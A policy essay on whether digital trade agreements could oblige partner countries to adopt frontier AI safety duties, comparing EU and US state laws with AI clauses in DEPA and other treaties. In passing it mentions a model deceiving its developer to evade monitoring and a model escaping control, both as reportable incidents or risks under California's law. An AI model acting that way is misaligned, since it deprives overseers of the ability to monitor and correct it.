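# Using digital trade agreements to spread AI safety obligations

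## What digital trade agreements do and what AI safety laws require

A digital trade agreement is a treaty, or a chapter of a larger treaty, that sets rules for trade by electronic means. These agreements cover matters such as customs duties on downloads, electronic signatures, the movement of data across borders and, since about 2020, artificial intelligence. In roughly the same years, the European Union and three American states have passed safety laws for developers of frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. These laws require developers to have their models evaluated, publish safety information or report incidents to a public authority.

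A government with an AI safety law has reason to want other countries to adopt similar rules. A dangerous model can do damage wherever people can access it, and domestic developers will complain if their foreign rivals don't face similar requirements. Trade agreements are an obvious candidate because they are one of the few instruments countries regularly use to bind each other on domestic regulation.

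### How trade agreements came to cover digital matters

In a trade agreement, governments promise how they will treat each other's goods, services and firms. The oldest kind of promise is to lower tariffs. Modern agreements also cover domestic rules on product standards, licensing and intellectual property, because a regulation can keep out a foreign product as effectively as a tariff can. The World Trade Organization (WTO) administers the rules that nearly all trading countries share. Smaller groups of countries make further commitments to each other in what trade lawyers call preferential agreements.

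WTO members opened a work programme on electronic commerce in 1998. It stalled, and Burri's *Digital Trade* describes much of WTO law as dated as a result. Governments that wanted digital rules wrote them into preferential agreements instead, and the United States was the main author for two decades. More than half of the new digital provisions introduced between 2000 and 2019 appeared in agreements that the US had signed, according to *Norm Entrepreneurship in Digital Trade* (Jones, Kira and Tavengerwei, 2024). The most ambitious of these agreements was the Trans-Pacific Partnership of 2016. The first Trump administration withdrew from it, and the other eleven signatories kept the digital chapter unchanged in its successor, the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP). The US–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA) followed in 2018 and a US–Japan digital agreement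 in 2019.

Many of the rules in the CPTPP's digital chapter limit what governments may do. Governments may not charge customs duties on electronic transmissions or demand the source code of mass-market software before allowing its sale. They must let businesses send data abroad, and may not require businesses to keep their computers in the country as a condition of operating there. A government can restrict data flows for a "legitimate public policy objective" if the restriction does not discriminate arbitrarily and goes no further than the objective requires.

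A safety duty is different because it would oblige a government to regulate. The chapter also has clauses that do this, and Burri describes two. One requires every CPTPP country to have a legal framework for electronic transactions that follows the principles of a United Nations model law or convention. The other requires every country to adopt or maintain a legal framework that protects the personal information of people who use electronic commerce, but it sets no benchmark beyond taking account of the principles of international bodies. A trade treaty can therefore require a partner to have a law on a given subject, and it can either tie the law's content to an outside text or leave nearly all of it to the partner.

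From 2020, smaller countries took the lead. In June of that year, Chile, New Zealand and Singapore concluded the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA), the first treaty devoted wholly to the digital economy. Singapore later made similar agreements with Australia, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Jones and colleagues compared twelve agreements from 2018 to 2023, clause by clause, on 34 issues. They found that the Singapore-led agreements kept the core of the American model and added 14 issues, including digital identity, electronic invoicing and AI governance. The older rules mainly protected American technology companies' market access, while the additions, most of them loosely worded, are meant more to promote common standards and cooperation between regulators.

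Digital provisions are now routine in trade agreements. *The Evolution of Digital Trade Law* (Burri, Vásquez Callo-Müller and Kugler, 2024) counts 432 preferential trade agreements made between January 2000 and November 2023. Of these, 214 had provisions on digital trade and 122 had a dedicated chapter. Of the 49 made after the start of 2020, 44 had digital trade provisions. But the United States grew less sure of its own model, and in October 2023 it withdrew its proposals on data flows, data location and source code from talks among some 90 WTO members.

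### Chapters, stand-alone agreements and partnerships

A country that wants a digital commitment from another can put it in one of three kinds of document.

Some digital trade rules form a binding chapter in a general trade agreement, as in the CPTPP and USMCA. Because these agreements cover many subjects, negotiators can offer a lower tariff on beef or easier visas for engineers in exchange for a digital concession. A stand-alone digital agreement such as DEPA is also a treaty, but it covers only digital matters, so it is quicker to negotiate but gives negotiators fewer concessions to exchange. Some stand-alone agreements amend an older free trade agreement between the same countries. The EU has instead used digital partnerships with Japan, Korea, Singapore and Canada. These are political arrangements for cooperation on technology and create no legal obligations.

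You can't reliably tell from its title whether an agreement is a trade agreement. Korea and Singapore called their 2023 treaty a Digital Partnership Agreement, but Jones and colleagues classify it as a trade agreement.

The form of a document also doesn't determine how much it requires. Political scientists distinguish hard from soft law by whether a commitment is binding, how precise it is, and whether a third party has authority to interpret and enforce it. A clause in a fully binding treaty can still be soft if its wording leaves almost everything to the discretion of the government that signed it. The usual example is the best-endeavour clause, which obliges a party to try, or to cooperate, without promising a result. For someone drafting an AI safety clause, the wording therefore matters more than the choice of document. A treaty clause stating that "The parties shall endeavour to promote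 the safe development of AI" would be law, but it would be hard for any government to breach.

### Source code, weights and what an evaluator can see

Trade law already deals extensively with access to software, and safety testing depends on access to models, so it helps to specify exactly which parts of a model can be inspected.

An algorithm is a series of steps for getting from an input to a result. Source code is the text in which programmers write those steps so that a computer can carry them out. In ordinary software, the source code determines what the program does, so an expert can in principle read it to work out how the program will behave.

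Programmers write the source code that trains an AI model and the code that runs it, but the model's behaviour comes mostly from its weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts. California's SB 53 defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that "helps determine how inputs are transformed into outputs". Nobody writes the weights by hand or can tell what the model will do by reading them. Stealing the weights is, for most purposes, stealing the model, whereas someone who steals only the training code still has to pay for the training.

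An evaluator can therefore have several levels of access. At the lightest level, the evaluator sends the model prompts and studies the answers. This reveals much about what the model can do, especially if the developer switches off the filters that apply to ordinary users or shows the model's chain of thought, the working text it produces before it answers. Prompting is less effective at revealing abilities that the model has but refuses to use. An evaluator with access to the weights can look for these abilities by retraining the model slightly or examining its internal activity as it runs. The evaluator can do this on the developer's own machines, without receiving a copy of the weights. Access to training code and records helps answer other questions, such as what data the model was trained on, which tests the developer ran and whether the published account of them is true.

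Each further level of access exposes more of the developer's confidential information, and a treaty clause that refers only to "access for evaluation" does not specify which level is required.

### The safety duties now in law

The laws that matter most for a drafter are those of the EU, California, New York and Illinois. The EU's law covers all its member states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as built on one regulatory template.

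| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Above 10^25 operations | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 |
| Annual revenue, for the fullest duties | No threshold | Above $500 million | Above $500 million | Above $500 million |
| Incident report | "Without undue delay" | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside check | Commission may evaluate a model | None required | None required | Annual audit of compliance |
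| Start | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 for registration, January 2028 for framework and audits |

The European Union's AI Act places duties on every provider of a general-purpose model and heavier ones on providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes this risk when a model's training takes more than 10^25 operations. Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission can fine providers. The Commission proposed changes to other parts of the Act in November 2025, so a drafter should work from the consolidated text.

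A voluntary Code of Practice fills in the detail of the Act, and signing it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) describes the Code's measures. A signatory writes a safety framework, reviews it every twelve months and gives the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy. It runs evaluations that are at least state of the art, and keeps a model off the market if the remaining risk is unacceptable by its own criteria. It also gives several independent evaluators free access to the model and its chain of thought. The Act goes further on access by letting the Commission evaluate a model itself and request access through a programming interface or other means, including source code.

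Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations therefore falls under the EU's heavier duties but outside California's law.

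Developers with revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk. This is the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys more than $1 billion of property, because a model helps with weapons of mass destruction, carries out serious crimes or cyberattacks without human oversight, or escapes control. With each new model, these developers must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments. Smaller frontier developers must publish a less detailed report. Both groups may redact trade secrets and security details if they explain why.

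Every frontier developer, large or small, must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If life is in imminent danger, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law defines these incidents narrowly. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts even if nobody is hurt, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke the behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A partner country that copied the 15-day deadline but wrote its own definition could end up with a very different duty.

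SB 53 requires a developer to report the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, but it does not require outside testing of the model. On the face of the text, a developer that used no third-party evaluators can comply by saying so.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same thresholds and almost the same definitions. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having facts that support a reasonable belief that it occurred. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the state and pay a share of the cost of running the scheme. Penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Registration is already open, and on 17 November the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New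 York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight, according to safety expert* (2026) reports that a second, proposed bill would add independent audits and possibly limits on computing power.

**Illinois.** The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also has a 72-hour deadline. Its novel requirement is that, from 1 January 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. A developer may not have a financial interest in its auditor or make the fee depend on the result. The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, but the developer can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no copies. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30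 days of receiving it.

The auditor checks whether the company did what the law and its own framework require, mostly by examining documents and internal controls rather than model weights. The auditor does not assess whether the model is dangerous, so a company that fully followed a weak framework could still get a clean report.

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* interprets all three state laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state, wherever the developer has its offices. It says a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations today, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

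Each of these state laws allows a developer to meet the incident-reporting duty by complying with an equivalent federal standard, once the state has designated one, but none has a similar route for a foreign standard. California's law lets officials forward incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but does not list any foreign regulator. A treaty under which governments accept or share each other's reports would require changes to laws like these.

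Congress could override the state laws, and members of both parties have proposed doing so. A House draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would suspend state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would also override state laws but would put a duty of care on AI firms and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Neither proposal had become law by early December 2026. The existing federal measure is an executive order that sets up a voluntary regime for frontier models.

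The Senate draft would give American trade negotiators a national safety law to offer as a model. If Congress instead suspended the state laws and put little in their place, negotiators could hardly ask a trading partner to adopt the duties those laws had imposed.

### Country A and Country B

The rest of the argument uses two invented countries. Country A's national law sets three requirements for frontier developers. They must have a public institute test each model before release, publish a safety framework and a report on each model, and report serious incidents to the government within 15 days.

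The second and third of these example duties closely resemble California's, so A's negotiators can cite a working law if their counterparts ask whether anyone else imposes them. They can't do this for the first duty, because none of the four laws requires every frontier model to be tested by a public institute before release. The EU comes closest. Developers evaluate their own models, a voluntary code provides for outside evaluators, and the Commission can examine models itself. The testing duty also requires deeper access to the model than the other duties do.

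Country B has no such law. At least one company based there trains frontier models and sells access to them in A, B and elsewhere.

Country A can apply its law to every model offered there, as the EU and the three states already do, so it does not need a treaty to reach that company's sales in A. But A cannot reach a model that the company offers only in B, or uses only inside its own offices, unless B legislates. If A and B have a trade agreement, or are both members of the WTO, B may also object that A's requirements break a promise about source code, data or equal treatment. Can a trade treaty make B adopt the three duties? If not, can A at least ensure that the treaty does not stop it from applying them to B's firms?

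## What existing agreements say about AI

The agreements described here give Country A's negotiators no precedent for the obligations they want Country B to accept. None of the AI clauses obliges a government to have frontier models evaluated, to make developers publish safety information or to collect incident reports. Most commit governments to recognise that AI matters, to try to develop frameworks for it and to talk to each other about it. Wording like this often looks stronger than it is, so a drafter needs a way to work out what a clause requires.

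### Reading a clause for legal force

According to Sävenborg's *The digital-only trade agreements* (2022), an analysis for Sweden's National Board of Trade, a commitment is legally enforceable only if its language is precise and committing and the agreement does not exclude it from dispute settlement. That procedure lets one country bring another before a tribunal.

The language test starts with the main verb. The table ranks five kinds of wording from weakest to strongest. All the examples come from the digital economy agreement that the UK and Singapore signed in 2022, so the same negotiators chose a different strength for each subject. The full text is in the UK government's *UK Singapore Digital Economy Agreement* (2023).

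| Wording | What the government must do | Subject in the UK–Singapore agreement |
|---|---|---|
| "The Parties recognise" | Nothing | The economic importance of AI |
| "shall endeavour to" | Make a real attempt, with no promise of a result | Frameworks for governing AI |
| "shall cooperate" | Take part in joint activity, largely of its own choosing | Digital inclusion |
| "shall adopt or maintain measures" | Have a law on the subject and decide most of the detail itself | Protection of online consumers |
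| "shall adopt or maintain measures" with listed contents | Have a law with those contents | Unsolicited commercial messages |

The strongest wording is for spam, on which the UK and Singapore have bound themselves more tightly than on AI. Each government must require senders either to let people opt out or to get their consent first. It must also ensure that messages identify their sender, and provide recourse against senders who break the rules. An AI safety duty would need the same structure, in which one government promises another to regulate private companies in a specified way.

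The strength of a "shall" clause depends on the action it requires. Sävenborg, for example, classes "the parties shall cooperate" as aspirational. Phrases such as "where appropriate" weaken a clause further, since the government itself usually decides what is appropriate. "Should" is only a recommendation and ranks below "shall endeavour". A "recognise" clause requires no action, but tribunals interpret treaty terms in context, so a statement that safe AI is important could influence how they read an obligation elsewhere in the same agreement.

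The dispute settlement test needs to be applied separately because agreements sometimes subject weak clauses to dispute settlement and exempt strong ones. *Digital Economy Agreements* (Burri, Vásquez Callo-Müller and Mesmer, 2025) compares ten treaties that deal only with digital matters. The US–Japan agreement of 2019 flatly prohibits data-localisation requirements, yet it is the only one of the ten without dispute settlement.

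DEPA began with the same kind of mismatch. Its original text excluded four articles from arbitration, but not the article on AI. The four included those on data flows and data location, which are among the most commercially important in any digital agreement. Negotiators probably excluded the articles they feared losing a case over, and the AI article was not one of them. A later protocol, in force since March 2024, removed the four exclusions.

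### DEPA's AI article

Li and Tanita (2024), in *AI-Related Disciplines*, treat DEPA's Article 8.2 as the foundational AI clause in trade agreements and compare other AI clauses with it. The article's wording is in the *Text of the DEPA*, from Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry.

In the first two paragraphs, the parties recognise that AI is spreading and that frameworks for governing it are important. Their main commitment is in paragraph 3, which says they "shall endeavour to promote the adoption of ethical and governance frameworks" for the trusted, safe and responsible use of AI. Paragraph 4 requires governments adopting these frameworks to try to consider international principles, such as explainability, transparency, fairness and human-centred values.

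This wording is several steps short of a safety duty. The government only has to try to promote the adoption of a framework, which need not be a law, and the wording does not specify who should adopt it.

Suppose countries A and B were both members of DEPA, and A complained that B had no AI safety law. A would request consultations, and if these did not settle the matter within 60 days, it could ask for a tribunal of three arbitrators. It would then have to show that B had not endeavoured to promote any framework. A would very probably lose, because B could point to voluntary guidelines for businesses, even if they never mentioned frontier models.

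The article also covers only the "use" of AI, while A's testing duty applies before release, when a model may have no users outside the company that made it. The stated reason for aligning frameworks across borders is to make AI easier to adopt and use in each country, so a tribunal could read the article's purpose as promoting trade at least as easily as preventing harm.

DEPA's general provisions are firmer and might be more useful to A. If one party asks another about an actual or proposed measure, the other "shall provide information and respond to questions". At each Joint Committee meeting, every party must also report on its plans and progress in implementing the agreement. A could therefore make B explain, in front of the other members, what it had done about AI governance. But these provisions cover what governments do, so they wouldn't give A information about a particular company's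 model.

The article may come to cover more countries. Burri and colleagues report that South Korea joined DEPA in 2024, that Peru had substantially concluded its accession talks by January 2026, and that China and Canada began the accession process in 2022. If China joined, the article would apply to a country with several frontier developers, but it would require no more of China than it does of Chile.

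### Singapore's other agreements and UK–India

Australia and Singapore signed their digital economy agreement in August 2020, two months after DEPA was signed, but theirs entered into force first. Tech Policy Press, citing a United Nations database, says the Australia–Singapore agreement was the first free trade agreement with a stand-alone AI article, while Li and Tanita say DEPA was.

Article 31 of the Singapore–Australia Digital Economy Agreement adds cooperation to DEPA's AI provisions. According to Li and Tanita, it encourages the two governments to exchange information on AI, support its commercialisation, and "collaborate and promote" ethical frameworks. Tech Policy Press calls the article typical of an "endeavor-based" style that now dominates. Sävenborg finds that the dispute settlement procedures of the wider Singapore–Australia trade agreement apply to the article, but its wording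 encourages action and does not require it.

The two governments also work together under a separate memorandum of understanding on AI. The current version, published by Australia's foreign affairs and trade department (DFAT), replaces one from March 2020. Its aims include shaping international frameworks, policies and standards for AI. Such memoranda create no legal obligations, but governments can conclude them without ratification.

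The UK–Singapore agreement comes somewhat closer to what A wants. Under Article 8.61-R, the parties "shall endeavour, where appropriate, to develop governance and policy frameworks" for AI. Developing frameworks is closer to legislating than promoting their adoption is. The article also covers the "development and use" of AI, so A could at least argue that testing before release falls within its scope.

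B could also use the article in its defence. In it, the parties recognise the importance of risk-based regulation that relies on "industry-led standards and risk management best practices". B could answer that its companies already follow an industry standard, and that compulsory testing by a public institute is not the kind of regulation the parties favour. A "recognise" clause would strengthen B's case but would not be enough to win it.

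The rest of the article lists ways the parties may cooperate, including exchanging information on "enforcement and compliance" and working on algorithmic transparency. The two governments could share incident reports under this heading if both wanted to, but neither could insist on it. Burri and colleagues presume that the dispute chapter of the underlying UK–Singapore trade agreement applies, because the parties did not exclude it.

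**UK–India.** The digital trade chapter of the UK–India agreement, in force since 15 July 2026, contains a shorter version of the same article. Article 12.17 covers "emerging technologies" and doesn't name AI itself, but a definition at the start of the chapter lists AI as one of seven such technologies, along with quantum technologies, digital twins and the Internet of Things. The parties "shall endeavour to develop governance and policy frameworks" to make the use of these technologies safe and trustworthy.

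The negotiators left out "where appropriate", which makes the clause slightly firmer than its Singapore counterpart. They left out the passage about industry-led standards, so B could not rely on it in reply. But they also dropped the word "development", so A would again have to argue about whether a rule on unreleased models concerns "use". Because the obligation covers emerging technologies in general, a government could claim to be meeting it through work that had little to do with frontier AI.

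The chapter requires the two countries to review it within five years. Separately, if either country later agrees rules on personal data, data flows or data location with a third country in a regional trade agreement, the other can demand consultations on extending equivalent rules to itself, but this right does not cover rules on AI.

### Two texts from outside the Singapore group

The Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body whose members include Saudi Arabia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Jordan, published its *Model Digital Economy Agreement* in February 2026. The model is not binding, but governments can use it as a template, so its wording may appear in future treaties.

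Much of the model agreement's AI article repeats DEPA's almost word for word, but one clause is weaker. Where DEPA's parties "shall endeavour" to promote governance frameworks, the model's parties "should" promote them. The organisation's commentary still describes the paragraph as a "shall endeavour" obligation, apparently by mistake, which is a good reason to check the verb in the treaty text. The commentary accurately calls the article as a whole "primarily aspirational and non-binding".

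One paragraph does use "shall", requiring the parties to promote transparency and accountability in automated tools for customs, licensing, certification and other trade administration, but only where this is appropriate and fits their domestic law. This would be a real but heavily qualified commitment on AI transparency. However, it concerns software that governments use on traders and puts no duty on the companies that develop frontier models.

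Enforcement under the model would be weak as well. If consultations fail, the parties may go to arbitration, but they must first agree in writing on the forum, the rules and how to appoint the arbitrators for that dispute. A government that expected to lose could block arbitration by refusing to agree.

Members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) announced on 24 October 2025 that they had substantially concluded negotiations on their Digital Economy Framework Agreement, which could become one of the largest agreements of this kind. Burri and colleagues left it out of their comparison because no text was public when they wrote. A drafter who wants to cite it as a precedent should work from the signed text, because a summary phrase such as "cooperation on AI" could describe almost any of the five kinds of wording in the table.

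### Agreements without an AI article

Neither USMCA nor the CPTPP has an AI article. Both date from 2018, before governments began writing such articles. But both have binding rules on data flows, data location and source code that apply to AI products as they do to other software. So a North American government that wanted a safety duty would have to add a new article to an agreement that already limits how it may regulate AI companies. The USMCA review due in 2026 is an obvious occasion to propose one.

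The European Union is a more surprising case because it has the broadest frontier AI law of any jurisdiction. It deals with its digital partners in two ways.

The EU launched digital partnerships with Japan and Korea in 2022, Singapore in early 2023 and Canada in late 2023. It has also agreed statements of digital trade principles with some partners. These documents discuss AI but create no legal obligations. The partnerships with Singapore and Korea both list AI as an area for joint action, along with cybersecurity, standards and conformity assessment (testing or certification to show that a product meets a legal requirement). Officials can therefore compare methods for evaluating models without a treaty, but either side can stop at any time.

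On the other track are digital trade agreements, which are binding treaties.

| EU digital trade agreement with | Status | AI article |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Signed 7 May 2025, in force 1 February 2026 | None; AI is one topic in an article on cooperation |
| Korea | Signed 10 June 2026 | None |
| Canada | Negotiations concluded 30 October 2026 | Text unpublished at that point |

Article 14 of the European Union's *Agreement on digital trade* (2026) with Singapore, on "Cooperation on Digital Trade Issues", lists AI as one topic for cooperation. As Burri and colleagues note, a footnote also includes "safe and trustworthy artificial intelligence" among the public aims that can justify restricting data flows. They found no AI article in the negotiated text with Korea, though it has a similar footnote. Both agreements use the dispute settlement rules of the older free trade agreements between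 the same parties. The EU's binding digital trade agreements therefore hardly mention AI, which it has discussed in non-binding settings.

Neither official summary of the contents of the EU-Canada digital trade agreement mentions AI, but the full text is needed to confirm whether it has an AI clause. The European Commission's *EU and Canada conclude negotiations on a digital trade agreement* (2026) describes rules on data flows, electronic contracts and invoices, spam and consumer protection. Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-European Union Digital Trade Agreement* (2026) lists areas in which Canada keeps its ability to regulate, such as privacy, culture and cybersecurity. The agreement still needs legal review and translation before the Commission can submit it to the Council and the European Parliament.

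One plausible reason the EU leaves AI out of its trade agreements is that it sees them mainly as a threat to its AI law. A government with that view would focus on exceptions that protect its freedom to regulate, and would look outside trade agreements for ways to persuade its partners to regulate too. Country A wants to use the same treaty to protect its own freedom to regulate and to persuade its partners to regulate.

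### How many agreements mention AI

Published counts of AI provisions vary widely, and a negotiator who quotes one should know what it includes.

*Shaping AI Rules Through Trade Agreements* (Global Issues, 2025) reports that the UN's Economic and Social Commission for Asia and the Pacific found explicit references to AI in 2.5 per cent of trade agreements worldwide. Of the 14 such agreements in the Asia-Pacific region, nine had provisions specifically on AI and five mentioned it as part of broader cooperation.

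*Rule-Makers, Rule-Takers, and Domestic Regulatory Space* (Khorana and Mahate, 2026) examines 16 agreements that cover 50 countries, or 24 parties if blocs such as the EU and ASEAN count as one each. It starts from agreements that Khorana and Mahate's earlier study identified as having AI-related provisions, and scores the clauses in five areas: data privacy, data flows, open government data, the location of computing, and domestic data infrastructure. Under this approach, a clause can count as "AI-relevant" without mentioning AI.

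| Source | Date | Dataset | Result | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Tanita | November 2023 | TAPED, a database of digital trade provisions | 5 agreements | Provisions dedicated to AI, or to emerging technology defined to include it |
| ESCAP, in Global Issues | February 2025 | ESCAP's own analysis | 2.5 per cent of agreements | Any explicit reference to AI |
| Burri and colleagues | November 2025 | Texts of 10 digital economy agreements | 7 agreements | An article on AI, or on advanced technologies including it |
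| Khorana and Mahate | 2026 | DESTA, a database of trade agreements, checked against TAPED | 16 agreements | AI-related agreements, scored on their data rules |

The totals depend partly on which treaties the researchers examined. Burri and colleagues considered only standalone digital agreements, so their seven don't include the AI wording in the UK's general trade agreements with New Zealand and India. Li and Tanita include the UK–New Zealand agreement but not the UK–Ukraine digital agreement, which has an AI article. The UK and Ukraine had signed that agreement by November 2023, but it was not yet in force.

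Percentages depend just as much on the denominator. Khorana and Mahate put the number of trade agreements in force at 375. ESCAP must have used a larger total, because 14 agreements alone would be nearly 4 per cent of 375. Two other figures are a WTO estimate of 2 per cent, which would be seven or eight of 375 agreements, and a count of 18 agreements, which would be almost 5 per cent. These two figures must therefore differ in date, base or definition, and it would be unwise to quote either without those details. As a share of agreements with digital trade chapters, the figure would be higher than any of these percentages, because there were only 142 such agreements by September 2025.

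Khorana and Mahate's findings on legal strength matter more to a drafter than their total. They scored each agreement from 1 to 5 on how prominent its provisions are, where they appear and how strongly they bind, weighting the three scores equally. They found that agreements are converging faster in the topics they cover than in legal strength. Provisions that protect data flows and prohibit data localisation are the most often binding. These mostly limit what governments may do, so an agreement could score well on this "AI index" without requiring anyone to make AI safer.

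### The closest existing wording to the three duties

Although no clause contains any of A's three duties, some use related language that A could borrow.

The wording closest to a testing obligation is in the UK–India article. Under it, the parties shall endeavour to cooperate on emerging technologies, which may include an active role in developing international standards and "conformity assessment procedures" that should "support the growth of emerging technologies". A testing obligation would have to change that purpose as well as the verb.

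DEPA's reference to transparency is relevant to published frameworks and model reports, though transparency is one of several principles for governments to consider. The Digital Cooperation Organization's paragraph on automated tools is more concrete, but it applies to public authorities.

The closest language on incidents is in the cybersecurity articles. Under the UK–India agreement, the two governments shall endeavour to cooperate to identify malicious intrusions and "to swiftly address cybersecurity incidents". This wording could cover hackers stealing a model's weights, but it would not cover a model deceiving its own developer, which California's law treats as a reportable incident in some cases. Even for a theft, the clause sets no deadline and doesn't require the company to tell anyone.

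Burri and colleagues think that soft provisions can prepare the way for binding ones as governments come to understand an issue better, and they cite the DEPA protocol as evidence. Sävenborg also warns against underestimating non-binding commitments where regulation is still developing, because early cooperation can keep national rules compatible. These arguments have some merit, but the protocol is weak evidence that AI clauses will become stronger. It gave arbitrators jurisdiction over articles on data and digital products. Article 8.2, the AI article, was already open to arbitration, and it is weak because it only says "endeavour to promote". To strengthen it, the parties would have to rewrite the sentence, and DEPA's Joint Committee, which considers proposed amendments, decides by consensus.

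## Choosing how an agreement would carry a safety duty

No existing clause would make Country B adopt the three duties, so Country A must choose among four main kinds of promise to ask for. B can promise to pass its own law. Each country can agree not to object when the other applies its safety rules to imported models. The two can accept each other's test results. Or they can create a forum where officials exchange findings and draft common test methods.

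| Route | What B takes on | Does it reach a model that B's company never offers in A? | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise to legislate | Passing and enforcing a safety law | Yes | B's government is willing to regulate its own developers |
| Protected right to regulate | Not objecting to A's rules | No | B won't legislate, but its developers want customers in A |
| Mutual recognition | Accepting A's results, and running tests that A can rely on | Only if B's law requires the test | Both countries have capable testers and similar tests |
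| Forum | Meetings, staff time and some disclosure | Only if B chooses to share what it knows | Test methods are unsettled, or the governments don't yet trust each other |

### A promise to legislate

Articles on personal data are the best model for a safety duty, and the European Union's digital trade agreement with Korea has a good one. Under Article 6, which is much like the CPTPP's clause on personal information, each party "shall adopt or maintain a legal framework" and should take account of international principles. The protection must not discriminate between individuals, and each party must publish guidance on how businesses can comply. Each party may still adopt its own privacy measures, including limits on sending data abroad, as long as its law leaves some generally available way to transfer data.

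All of this carries over to AI fairly easily. B would have to maintain a legal framework for the safety of frontier models, take account of international principles, treat domestic and foreign developers alike and publish guidance. A could still set stricter rules.

B's legislature would write the law, which makes the promise easier to accept but also easier to satisfy with a weak law. A would therefore want the treaty to list the law's minimum contents, as the UK–Singapore agreement does for spam. Article 12 of the EU–Korea agreement has a similar list for consumer protection, which includes measures that "ensure the safety of goods and, where applicable, services". So trade negotiators have already accepted a binding duty to regulate the safety of services, although only for consumers and only in normal or reasonably foreseeable use.

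The precedent has limits. The EU and Korea both had comprehensive data protection laws before they negotiated, so Article 6 did not require either to pass a new law. It shows that governments will lock in a law they already have, but it is weaker evidence that B would write a new one because a treaty required it. The agreement is also not yet in force. The European Parliament's trade committee backed it by 32 votes to five, and the full Parliament was due to vote in December, according to The Brussels Times' *EU edges towards landmark digital trade pact with South Korea* (2026).

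### A protected right to regulate imported models

If A cares mainly about the models its own residents use, it can apply its law to those models and ask B only for a promise not to object. The EU–Korea agreement contains several such provisions. In Article 3, the parties reaffirm their right to regulate for aims that include safety. Article 11 preserves regulators' right to demand source code for inspection, subject to conditions.

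The most useful provision for A is a footnote to the article on data flows. That article bans governments from requiring approval before a company sends data to the other party's territory. The footnote confirms that the ban does not stop a government from requiring certification or conformity assessment of technology products and services, "including Artificial Intelligence", before anyone sells or uses them in its territory. Such a requirement is close to A's testing duty. But the footnote only clarifies one ban, so A would want a general statement that covers the whole agreement.

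This route requires the least of B, which passes no law and spends no money, so it suits a reluctant partner. B's developer bears the cost, but only if it wants to sell in A.

### Mutual recognition

Mutual recognition means that each country accepts the other's testing or inspection, even if their laws differ. Medicines are a useful precedent because governments rely on each other's inspections even though a mistake can kill people. American and European inspectors check whether drug factories follow good manufacturing practice, a set of requirements for production and quality control. Since November 2017, they have largely avoided repeating each other's inspections. The rules are in the US Trade Representative's *United States – European Union Amended Sectoral Annex*.

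1. Each side lists its inspectorates, and the other side assesses them against seven criteria. These include legal power to inspect, control of conflicts of interest, sufficient resources, trained inspectors and the means to act against bad products. Each European authority had to send the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an audit report, four inspection reports and inspectors' training files, among other documents. Procedures do not have to be identical.
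2. A joint committee keeps a public list of the authorities that pass.
3. Each side must accept a listed authority's documents about factories in that authority's territory. Accepting a document means relying on its factual findings, so the importing side still decides what to do about them. It can refuse a particular document, for example because the report is inconsistent, but it has to give reasons.
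4. As a safeguard, either side may still send its own inspectors. This should be exceptional, and the local authority has a right to join the visit.
5. Either side may suspend its recognition of an authority, with written reasons. The whole annex would also have lapsed on 15 July 2019 if the FDA had not finished assessing every EU country whose papers it had received.

In other fields, governments often designate private laboratories instead of public inspectorates. B could likewise designate a public AI institute or a private evaluator.

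The medicines arrangement took two attempts. The EU and the US first agreed to rely on each other's inspections in 1998 but never fully implemented the agreement, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026). The second version took effect in 2017. The FDA approved the last country, Slovakia, on 11 July 2019, four days before the deadline. Assessing all 28 countries took five years, according to Agence Europe's *Mutual Recognition Agreement on pharmaceutical inspections finalised*. The FDA did not finish the assessments for veterinary medicines until May 2026, and human vaccines are still outside the arrangement.

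The second attempt worked partly because much of what it needed was already in place. Both sides had inspectorates that checked factories against comparable requirements, and they had tried out cooperation in pilot projects. American law allowed the FDA to recognise foreign inspections. The deadline probably helped too.

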